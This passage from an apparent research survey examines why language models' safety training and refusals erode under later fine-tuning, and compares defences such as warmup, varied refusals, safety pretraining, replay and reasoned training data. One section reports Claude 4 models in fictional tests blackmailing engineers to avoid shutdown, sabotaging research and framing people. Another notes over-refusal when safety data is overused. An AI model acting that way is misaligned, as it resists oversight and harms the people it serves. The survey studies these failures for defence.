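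These refusals also lasted longer. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the new model gave harmful responses to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the new model still gave harmful responses to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. This comparison did not include a model trained on the same number of extra refusals without the harmful openings, so some of the benefit may come from the additional safety training.

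This result counts against the outlier hypothesis. Text that breaks off in the middle of a harmful answer to apologize is unnatural, and Qi and colleagues describe these examples as outlier cases. If they made refusals more durable, low perplexity cannot be essential. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models, with worse results. Llama-3-8B, trained on fixed refusals this way, gave harmful responses to 77.4% of requests before later training and 82.0% after it. The increase was small only because the model already answered most harmful requests. The method did make Mistral safer at first, but later training raised its rate of harmful responses to 85.2%, almost the same as with ordinary fixed refusals. The results may differ from those of Qi and colleagues because Zhang and colleagues started from pretrained models rather than a chat model that already refused well.

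The order of training can also add depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

The other remedy from Qi and colleagues protects the opening during later training. It multiplies the gradient for each token by a weight

$$w = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta r}}$$

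where $r$ is how much the log probability of that token has risen above its value in the original chat model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1. Suppose training has made a token about seven times as likely as before, so that $r=2$. The second to fifth tokens have $\beta=2$, so such a token now trains at 4% of full strength. Later tokens have $\beta=0.1$ and still train at 90%.

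With this protection, the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. But the method also included a warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten steps. Ordinary fine-tuning with warmup gave a rate of 3.8%, while protection without warmup gave 23.1%. For database queries, either one was enough by itself. For deliberately harmful data, warmup alone had no effect, and the protection accounted for most of the benefit.

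Starting the later training with small steps was therefore enough to keep most refusals intact in these harmless cases. This supports the idea that a few oversized early steps cause the damage. How long a fixed refusal lasts therefore depends heavily on a later training setting that someone other than the original developer may choose.

### How curvature could bend training toward refusals

Large updates to the opening explain some of the damage, but a model has billions of weights, and one might still expect training on mathematics or summaries to leave the few that matter for refusals alone. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose an explanation based on curvature. They begin with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a small change $\Delta$,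 the damage to a safe behavior is approximately

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

In two small chat models, a few directions in the space of weights accounted for most of this sensitivity. If ten directions out of a billion mattered, only about a hundred-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along them. Random updates should therefore be almost harmless.

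Real updates are not random, and their direction changes as training proceeds. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. Refusals depend only on $b$. Later training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + c\,a\,b$$

The gradient for $b$ is $ca$, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only $a$ and appears safe. After a short time $t$, $a$ has grown to about $t$. The gradient for $b$ is now about $ct$, and $b$ has moved to about $-ct^2/2$. If refusals have sensitivity $\lambda$ to changes in $b$, then

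$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a more general result, a lower bound on the damage early in training. It holds when sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the first updates miss those directions, and the curvature of the new task, here $c$, bends later updates toward them. Under these conditions, a defense that only keeps the first updates away from the sensitive directions would fail.

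Their experiments partly support this. They fine-tuned the two models on seven datasets and calculated how much the resulting weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally larger for more damaging data, such as bad medical advice, than for dialogue summaries or mathematics. With LoRA adapters, the relationship was unclear. They did not measure the curvature term, which requires too much computation, so the bending itself remains untested.

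Springer and colleagues also describe the loss of safety as unavoidable, but this follows only when all three conditions hold. In their results, training LLaMA-3.2-3B with LoRA on summaries or on mathematics left its harmfulness score at 1.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.11 before. Damage that grows with the fourth power of time also fits poorly with Qi and colleagues' experiments. Such damage starts very slowly, but most of the damage in those experiments came within ten steps, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest. That looks more like training that directly changes the model along the sensitive directions, a case that Springer and colleagues treat separately and in which damage grows with the square of time.

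### A broken link between recognition and refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the problem near the model's output. In their account, a model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then connects that recognition to a refusal. Later training on harmless data breaks the connection, but the model can still recognize harmful content.

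In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received extra safety training until it fulfilled none of the harmful requests in a test. All its weights were then trained on 100 ordinary instructions for five epochs, or about 25 steps. Afterward, it fulfilled 85.7% of the harmful requests if the extra safety training had used 256 examples, and 59.6% if it had used about 10,000. Another version was trained on science questions instead of safety examples, and its accuracy on those questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4% after training on the same 100 instructions.

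Harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals without conflicting directly with its safety training, though conflicting examples make the damage worse. To test the common explanation that a few conflicting examples cause the damage, Guo and colleagues trained models on the 100 instructions whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. Depending on their earlier safety training, the models still fulfilled 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random instructions.

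They also used the Fisher matrix, to measure how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to changes in the weights. Like Springer and colleagues, they found this sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. The top direction accounted for 49% of it, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety training reduced the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 ordinary instructions, it stayed low in the middle of the network but rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

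Three further tests support the idea of a broken route, but less strongly than they appear to. Replacing the damaged model's last-layer state with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But hardly any calculation remains between that state and the first token of the answer, so the replacement would have this effect wherever in the network the damage had begun. Making answers begin with an apology cut harmful responses from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of what is harmful survived, but Qi and colleagues showed that a pretrained model with no safety training responds to such an opening in much the same way. Ten safety examples restored refusals completely, but as with Llama 2, they may have taught refusal from scratch.

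### Where the two accounts disagree

In both accounts, refusals depend on a few sensitive directions. In Springer and colleagues' theory, a safe model is fragile because it is highly sensitive in those directions from the start. Guo and colleagues, however, found that safety training makes the model much less sensitive in them, and that the sensitivity returns only after harmless training.

Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement. Guo and colleagues calculate sensitivity from the gradients of correct refusals, which shrink as refusals become more likely. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its logit is $1-p$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.99 reduces the square of that gradient from 0.81 to 0.0001. Safety training would therefore lower the measured sensitivity even if it made refusals no harder to remove. The later rise in the last layer could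 likewise be a result of the model refusing less, rather than the cause. Comparing models that give refusals the same probability would help settle this. Springer and colleagues' results can't settle it either, because they did not measure their models before safety training.

The accounts also suggest different defenses. If curvature gradually bends training toward directions that affect refusals, a developer has to track those sensitive directions throughout. If the damage is a quick disturbance near the output, smaller updates should help. With a LoRA adapter, training on 100 ordinary instructions raised harmful responses to 24.5%, compared with 85.7% without the adapter. After 5,000 instructions the figure was 58.8%, so limiting the updates mostly delayed the loss. Both mechanisms could be at work, with the disturbance dominating early and a slower drift later.

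Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested the routing account on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied the same probes unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others.

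This result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that the models still recognize harmful requests but fail somewhere between recognizing and refusing them. The probes stayed fixed, so they could not have learned a new distinction from the damaged models. The results don't support placing the fault in the last layer, because in five of the eight models the separation had visibly shrunk by halfway through the network.

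The separation also shrank before most of the change in behavior. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, it had fallen to 50% by step 25 of 200 and finished at 45%. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points by step 25. A developer who tracked the separation during fine-tuning might therefore see refusals weakening before a test of the model's answers showed the full loss.

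## Whether more alignment training makes a model revert faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training undoes safety training so easily because safety examples make up a tiny share of everything a language model trains on. They call a model elastic if a little further training returns it to roughly the behavior it had after pretraining. They also claim that the more alignment training a model has had (training toward the behavior its developer wants, such as safety training), the faster it returns. Of the claims about aligned models, this comes closest to saying that large gains are the least durable.

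### A model as a compressor

The theory starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The compression rate for a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means a better fit. Training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

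Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a branching tree. Every answer is a path through the tree, and every branch carries the share of answers that follow it. A model of limited size learns these shares exactly down to a certain depth, and larger models reach deeper. If a model trains on several datasets, the theory assumes that it learns the shares in the combined pool:

$$p_{\text{pool}} = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}$$

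Here $D_1$ is the large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ is the small alignment dataset, and $D_3$ is a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. The bars denote size. According to the theorem, as $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With a million pretraining examples and a thousand alignment examples, it changes about a thousand times as fast.

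In an invented example, every answer begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry." The pool contains 10,000 pretraining answers and 100 alignment answers, and later training adds ten answers that all begin with "Sure."

| Dataset | Share beginning "Sorry" | Bits per answer before | Bits per answer after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (10,000) | 50% | 1.000045 | 1.000035 | −0.000011 |
| Alignment (100) | 90% | 0.990903 | 0.992043 | +0.001140 |

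The fit to the alignment data changes about a hundred times as much, which matches the ratio of the sizes. The pooled shares give the shortest possible total code for the first two datasets, and near a minimum a small shift hardly changes the total. Whatever one dataset loses, the other must therefore gain:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 + |D_2|\,\Delta_2 \approx 0$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in bits per answer. The pretraining dataset spreads its part of the change over a hundred times as many answers.

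### What the pool leaves out

This equation also reveals a problem with the published theorem, in which the fit to both datasets moves in the same direction. For the pretraining data, the proof drops a term as large as its result, and restoring that term reverses the result's sign. The ratio still holds after the correction, but it gives only the relative sizes of the two changes. Their direction depends on the new data. If the ten new answers had all begun "Sorry," the fit to the alignment data would have improved. The argument shows that the fit to a small dataset is easy to change, but not that a model tends to revert.

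A more serious problem is that the pool ignores the order of training. In the example, the pooled model begins with "Sorry" 50.4% of the time, so the alignment data have hardly affected it. Real alignment training comes after pretraining and can change behavior almost completely, as it did with Llama 2's refusals. A model that always matched the pool would never become so well aligned or show catastrophic forgetting.

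Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is a different assumption, that the branch shares follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are far more common than the rest. But the ratio follows from pooling the data even without that assumption. A project page from Peking University gives another version of the theorem, in which the alignment data and the later data each resemble part of the pretraining data. This version is more realistic, but it still pools all the data.

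The theorem also doesn't imply that more alignment training makes a model revert faster. If the alignment dataset in the example had 200 answers instead of 100, the ten new answers would increase the bits needed to encode it by 0.00113 instead of 0.00114. The spring analogy treats a larger dataset as a stiffer spring, which suggests that extra alignment data should slow reversion. Support for the claim about faster reversion therefore has to come from experiments.

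### Going back is easier than going forward

Ji and colleagues tested two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on general instructions, questions about common misconceptions, or safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They split each dataset into thirds and saved a copy of the model after each third. They then had the copies answer new prompts, and trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers.

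Training backward, with the second copy learning from the first, gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. The gap was often much smaller with safe answers, as in one Llama2-13B comparison where the losses were 0.2320 and 0.2327.

A pull toward pretraining is only one possible explanation for this consistent result. The later copy had already trained on everything the earlier one had, so it may already have been likely to produce answers like the earlier copy's. The two directions also used different answers as training targets. If later copies write less predictable answers, those answers are harder for any model to learn. Training a third, unrelated model on each set of answers separately would show how much of the gap comes from the answers.

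### More training, then a faster fall

Rebound is the effect that matters most for durability. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the models continued film reviews from the first few words, and a classifier measured how often the result was positive. In the other, they answered questions from BeaverTails, with safe answers as the positive examples and unsafe answers as the negative ones, and a separate model scored the safety of their responses.

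Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster over the first few negative examples before slowing and leveling off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained state, and the later slowdown to resistance, because it has nearly returned to that state. They saw the same pattern on the film reviews when the negative training came first, and when they used DPO for the reversal.

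The effect also grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterward. TinyLlama, a small model, showed the same pattern with more pretraining, across checkpoints saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. An earlier set of checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens, showed the same trend on film reviews. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights also showed rebound.

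These trends are in the direction the theory predicts, but testing its quantitative prediction would require measuring whether the effect grows in proportion to the pretraining data. The trends may also arise because larger models learn more from each example, in both the positive and negative stages. Comparing models of different sizes that had reached the same score before the reversal would help distinguish these explanations.

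### Rate, share and final level

A model can fall faster from a higher score without any spring-like force pulling it back. This is the shared-score problem from the study of invented concepts. If every 200 negative examples remove half of a model's remaining gain, the better-trained model loses more points but stays ahead, and both models fall more slowly as their gains shrink. In the two-layer linear network, the strong association even lost a larger share than the weak one, but never fell below it.

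Extra positive training did harm only if the models that received more of it ended up worse after the negative training than those that received less. Ji and colleagues claim this happened, reporting that the models with the most positive training ended up worst. They show these results as curves without a table of scores, so it is hard to judge how much worse those models were.

Elasticity would not easily explain such a crossing. If every copy were returning to the same pretrained state, the curves should meet there, and the copy trained on the most positive reviews should not end up lowest. Training on 10,000 positive reviews may instead have taught the model about writing reviews in general, which then helped it learn from negative ones. Training a control model on neutral reviews first could test this.

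### Back to the baseline, with something left over

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), a different group from the one that trained models on competing conditional behaviors, repeated much of the rebound experiment in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with up to 8,192 examples in each stage and three runs per setting. Models trained to be safe returned quickly to their original level when they were trained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to give bad advice also recovered quickly when they were trained on good advice. The curves met at the baseline, so the results support a fast return but don't support the claim that models with more training end at a lower level.

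Huang and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training answers matters. In the simplest version of their theory, the model outputs one token, and changing one token's score does not directly affect the others. If $S$ is the probability of an aligned token, one small training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,\big[\,d - S\,c_+ + (1-S)\,c_-\,\big]$$

Here $d$, the driving force, measures how much more the new data resemble the model's aligned outputs than its other outputs. The remaining terms in the brackets are the rebound force. The concentration $c_+$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned outputs, given that the output is aligned, and $c_-$ is the same sum for the other outputs, given that the output is not aligned. If the only aligned output is one fixed refusal, $c_+$ is 1, and if there are ten equally likely refusals, it is 0.1.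 When $S$ is 0.9 and $c_-$ is 0.1, the rebound force is −0.89 for the fixed refusal and −0.08 for the ten.

If the new data match the model's own outputs exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound force and the model does not change. A better-aligned model can also fall more slowly under the formula. With the fixed refusal and no driving force, the score falls by 0.080 per step at $S=0.9$ and by 0.113 at $S=0.5$, ignoring the learning rate. The bracket is larger at $S=0.9$, but the smaller factor $S(1-S)$ outweighs it.

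The researchers tested the role of variety by training models on four kinds of safe answer to the same harmful requests: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, natural answers from Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. In both cases, models with less varied safety training lost safety faster when compared at the same safety score. More varied training had also produced higher initial safety scores, so the larger gains lasted longer in this experiment. But the researchers trained and tested on the same set of requests, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

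They also checked what remained after a model's behavior had returned to its baseline. On BeaverTails, Gemma-2-2B originally gave a typical token of the safe training answers a probability of about 25%. In one run, after the safety training had been reversed, the probability was 32% for a copy that had received 128 steps of it and 35% for a copy that had received 1,024. The copies with longer safety training also relearned safe behavior faster, even though all the copies restarted from about the same score. This faster relearning is a form of what Ebbinghaus called savings, and it suggests that extra alignment training has a larger lasting effect on the model, even when that effect is no longer visible in its answers.

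Some of the leftover probability may come from practice on the requests. The reversal used the same kinds of requests as the safety training, and copies with more safety training may have needed a longer reversal. The comparison doesn't include a model that went through only the reversal, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from this practice.

### When later training is not the opposite

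All of Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments trained models directly against the behavior they had just learned. This reasonably approximates what someone deliberately removing safeguards would do, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical text isn't trying to remove them. The medical text may weaken refusals without making the model resemble its pretrained version.

Harmless data can push a model in that direction. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, selected by the size of the gradient each produced. They measured the results with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart.

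| Model and gradients | Harmful requests fulfilled | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middling | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middling | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, the models fulfilled 2.1% and 3.2% of the harmful requests. Training on the instructions with the largest gradients did the most damage and left both models closer to their pretrained versions than training on those with mid-sized gradients did. But the damaged Llama model was still much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one.

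Bach and colleagues also found that the largest gradients tended to come from questions with very short answers, which chat models seldom give. Some of the movement may therefore reflect a change in how the models write rather than a return to how they once handled harmful requests. The largest gradients pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained weights than medium-sized ones did, and only in parts of the last layer.

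*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) looked for elasticity over a much longer run and did not find it. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave all the models the same post-training, including about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. This made the models that had started out worst choose misaligned actions less often. Finally, the researchers trained the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and tested them on scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Throughout this last stage, the models chose the misaligned action about as often as they had just after post-training, and did not drift back to their pretraining levels.

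The pretraining data outweighed the fine-tuning data by more than a hundred to one, a ratio that suits the theory well. A large ratio does not by itself make a model revert, which is what we would expect from the corrected theorem. But the test measured choices between two written options, not refusals, and the last stage reused multiple-choice questions that the models had already seen. Tice and colleagues limit their conclusion to this training setup, and other work from the project describes harmless fine-tuning that did move models back toward their earlier rates.

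A model can lose its refusals without becoming more like its pretrained version, so training on harmless data can make it less safe even if it doesn't revert. To distinguish lost refusals from reversion, a developer would have to measure both the model's safety and its distance from the pretrained version during the later training.

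## Keeping safety training through domain adaptation

Adapting a chat model to medicine, law or programming often changes how it answers dangerous requests, though the company adapting it rarely wants that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) that a few deliberately harmful examples could weaken a model's safety training, and so could ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Some of the same researchers later traced the damage to the first few tokens of an answer. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, cite similar losses in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

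### How much safety a model loses

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured what happens when one model goes through several fields in turn. (They are a different group from the one that located lost refusals near the model's output.) They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for three epochs on 5,000 examples from each field, with a new LoRA adapter each time. Their safety score is the average of three test results, each out of 100:

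$$\text{safety} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{refusal rate} + \text{truthfulness} + (100 - \text{bias})\big]$$

The table shows the score after training on each field for ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with 10% safety data mixed in, and SafeAnchor, the researchers' own method, which restricts how training can change the weights.

| After training on | Ordinary | 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
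| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's score fell 13.1 points after training on medicine, another 16.8 after law and another 17.9 after code. The losses also grew as a share of the remaining score, from 14% to 21% to 29%. The order of the fields made little difference to the final score, which stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 on the same sequence.

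Guo and colleagues measured several safety behaviors but published only their average at each stage, so we can't tell which behavior failed first. However, the drop in the average is too large to come from refusals alone. Refusals make up a third of the score and cannot fall by more than 100 points, so they can explain at most 33.3 of the 47.8 points lost by the end of the code stage. Truthfulness and bias must have worsened by at least 43 points combined, which is surprising because the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8.

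Gan and colleagues examined one finished model each for mathematics, code and medicine. They found that safety had weakened in the mathematics and code models but held up well in the medical model. The three models come from different developers and model families, so the difference may have nothing to do with their fields. The medical model's developer may have done more safety training.

### Teaching safety earlier

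If a behavior lasts longer when a model encounters it during pretraining, as ordinary skills did in the experiments on early exposure, safety training could start then too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they received safety data, the models trained only on text rated as safe.

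The safety data consisted of harmful web passages that another language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Some runs also included harmful text with a special tag scattered through it. All the models then received the same instruction training, which included some safety examples, followed by one epoch of training on grade-school mathematics.

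The benefits of safety data in pretraining were clearest after fine-tuning on mathematics. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models after this fine-tuning were those that started seeing safety data about 20% of the way through pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the safest models were those that started at 20% or 60%, and the least safe were those that had seen only safe text.

The 20% models had seen less safety data than the models that received it from the start, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a stable grasp of language before it can learn safety deeply, but they did not test this. They report the attack rates only as graphs, with error ranges that reflect repeated sampling of answers. These ranges don't show how much pretraining runs with the same schedule would differ, so the preference for starting at 20% over starting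 immediately is tentative.

The best time to introduce tagged text also depended on the method used to generate the model's output. One method that relies on the tag, SafeBeam, develops ten candidate continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag. With SafeBeam, models did best when training included tagged text from the beginning. This makes sense because SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful content, which more training strengthens.

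Starting earlier also made it easier for a probe to separate safe text from harmful text in the models' internal states. That may help with monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals will last. In the 138 fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues examined, probes could still pick out harmful requests after refusals had weakened.

Each pretraining run used 32 GPUs for six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 16 GPU-hours for a fine-tuning run. For a developer who is pretraining a model anyway, the only extra work is preparing the safety data, but a hospital that downloads a finished model cannot use this method. The safety data did no visible harm to other abilities. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 37.2% with safety data from the start and 36.1% with none.

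The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, who found that models trained this way from the start held up better under benign fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead remove dangerous material from pretraining and argue that this makes safeguards hard to tamper with. Their argument is compatible with the poor results for models that saw only safe text, because Sam and colleagues tested for a broad range of harms, including toxic language, which a model can produce without special knowledge. For a narrow danger such as biological weapons, filtering can withhold the necessary knowledge. Later training on legal text might make a filtered model willing to answer, but it would not supply the missing details.

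### Teaching reasons and varied cases

Anthropic tried to make safety training cover more situations by changing its content. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to stop doing this. They measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a scenario gave it the opportunity.

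| Extra training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In both 30-million-token sets, the model declined the harmful option in every example. The sets differed in whether the model explained its choice in terms of its values. The results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000 examples, so the gap is not due to the number of examples.

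The last row is more surprising because in that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Another copy of Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their number. The copy trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like the test did little to improve behavior elsewhere.

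Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. In one comparison, doing this before any chat examples cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

To see whether such gains would last, the researchers gave four copies of a smaller Claude model different amounts of this training, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the copies that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which makes it further safety training rather than later training in the sense used here. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same gains would survive training on 5,000 medical questions.

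Anthropic's finished models provide indirect evidence. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, after much more training than the experimental copies received. However, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and later models differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

Seven months after this work, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the first also describes training that worked only on situations like those in its examples. Kutasov and colleagues found a similarly narrow effect in Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved much better in one scenario when the AI in it was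 named Claude than when it had another name. Companies that adapt a model to their own field often give it a new name and role, so they could lose some of the effect of safety training even before they change the model's weights.

Training that covers more situations might also last longer. In Huang, Chen and Dong's experiments, varied safe answers outlasted a fixed refusal, and in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, natural answers outlasted stock phrases. Nobody has compared answers with and without reasons after the same unrelated fine-tuning. Trying the method takes only 3 million tokens of data, though writing them requires a capable model that already behaves well.

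### Moving the model less

Safety training can also last longer if the later training changes the model less. One way to measure the change is the KL divergence between the model before fine-tuning, $\pi_0$, and the model after it, $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $y$ to a prompt. The divergence is large if the new model assigns very little probability to answers the old model often gave.

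*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used this measure to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's simplest experiment, a small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if the one in the picture is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. The invented numbers below show two ways of learning to do this for a picture of a 4.

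| Model | "4" | "8" | "7" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| After a small change | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.30 |
| After a large change | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.31 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 98% of the time, but the last one has stopped producing one of the acceptable answers. Supervised fine-tuning can cause this if every training label is "4." In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own answers and is rewarded for both "4" and "8," so the reward doesn't push it away from either.

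The network had also learned to recognize clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based only on the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both kinds of training. They then calculated the labels that would solve the task with the smallest divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the network trained on rather than from the method itself.

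The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning again preserved older abilities better, but KL divergence explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the small network.

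*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The experiments did confirm that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, as did supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can expect training on a model's own answers to help, but KL divergence alone is not a reliable predictor of how much a model will forget.

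Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with six general benchmarks. One covers truthfulness, but none covers refusals. Bach and colleagues' results in the last section suggest that the idea may extend to safety, because the models that lost more of their refusals had moved further from the original chat model. Still, a developer who measures divergence on medical questions could miss a change that affects only dangerous requests.

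Reinforcement learning is also limited in practice because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives at least occasionally, so it suits a hospital that wants more careful reasoning about familiar diseases better than one that needs the model to learn about a new drug. It also requires a reliable way to score answers and usually much more computing than supervised fine-tuning. When supervised fine-tuning is the only option, raising the learning rate gradually requires almost nothing extra. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests on dialogue summaries, it prevented most of the damage.

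### Replaying safety examples

Mixing safety examples into other training data is the simplest defense. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2024) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made instruction-trained models much safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

A small share of safety data worked less well when Guo and colleagues trained a model on several fields in turn. With 10% safety data, the model's safety score after three fields was 64.8, compared with 43.6 without it, and accuracy in the three fields was only 1.8 points lower. But the safety score still fell by about nine points with each of the first three fields. A developer who tested the model only after medicine would have seen a score of 82.5 and might have thought the problem was solved.

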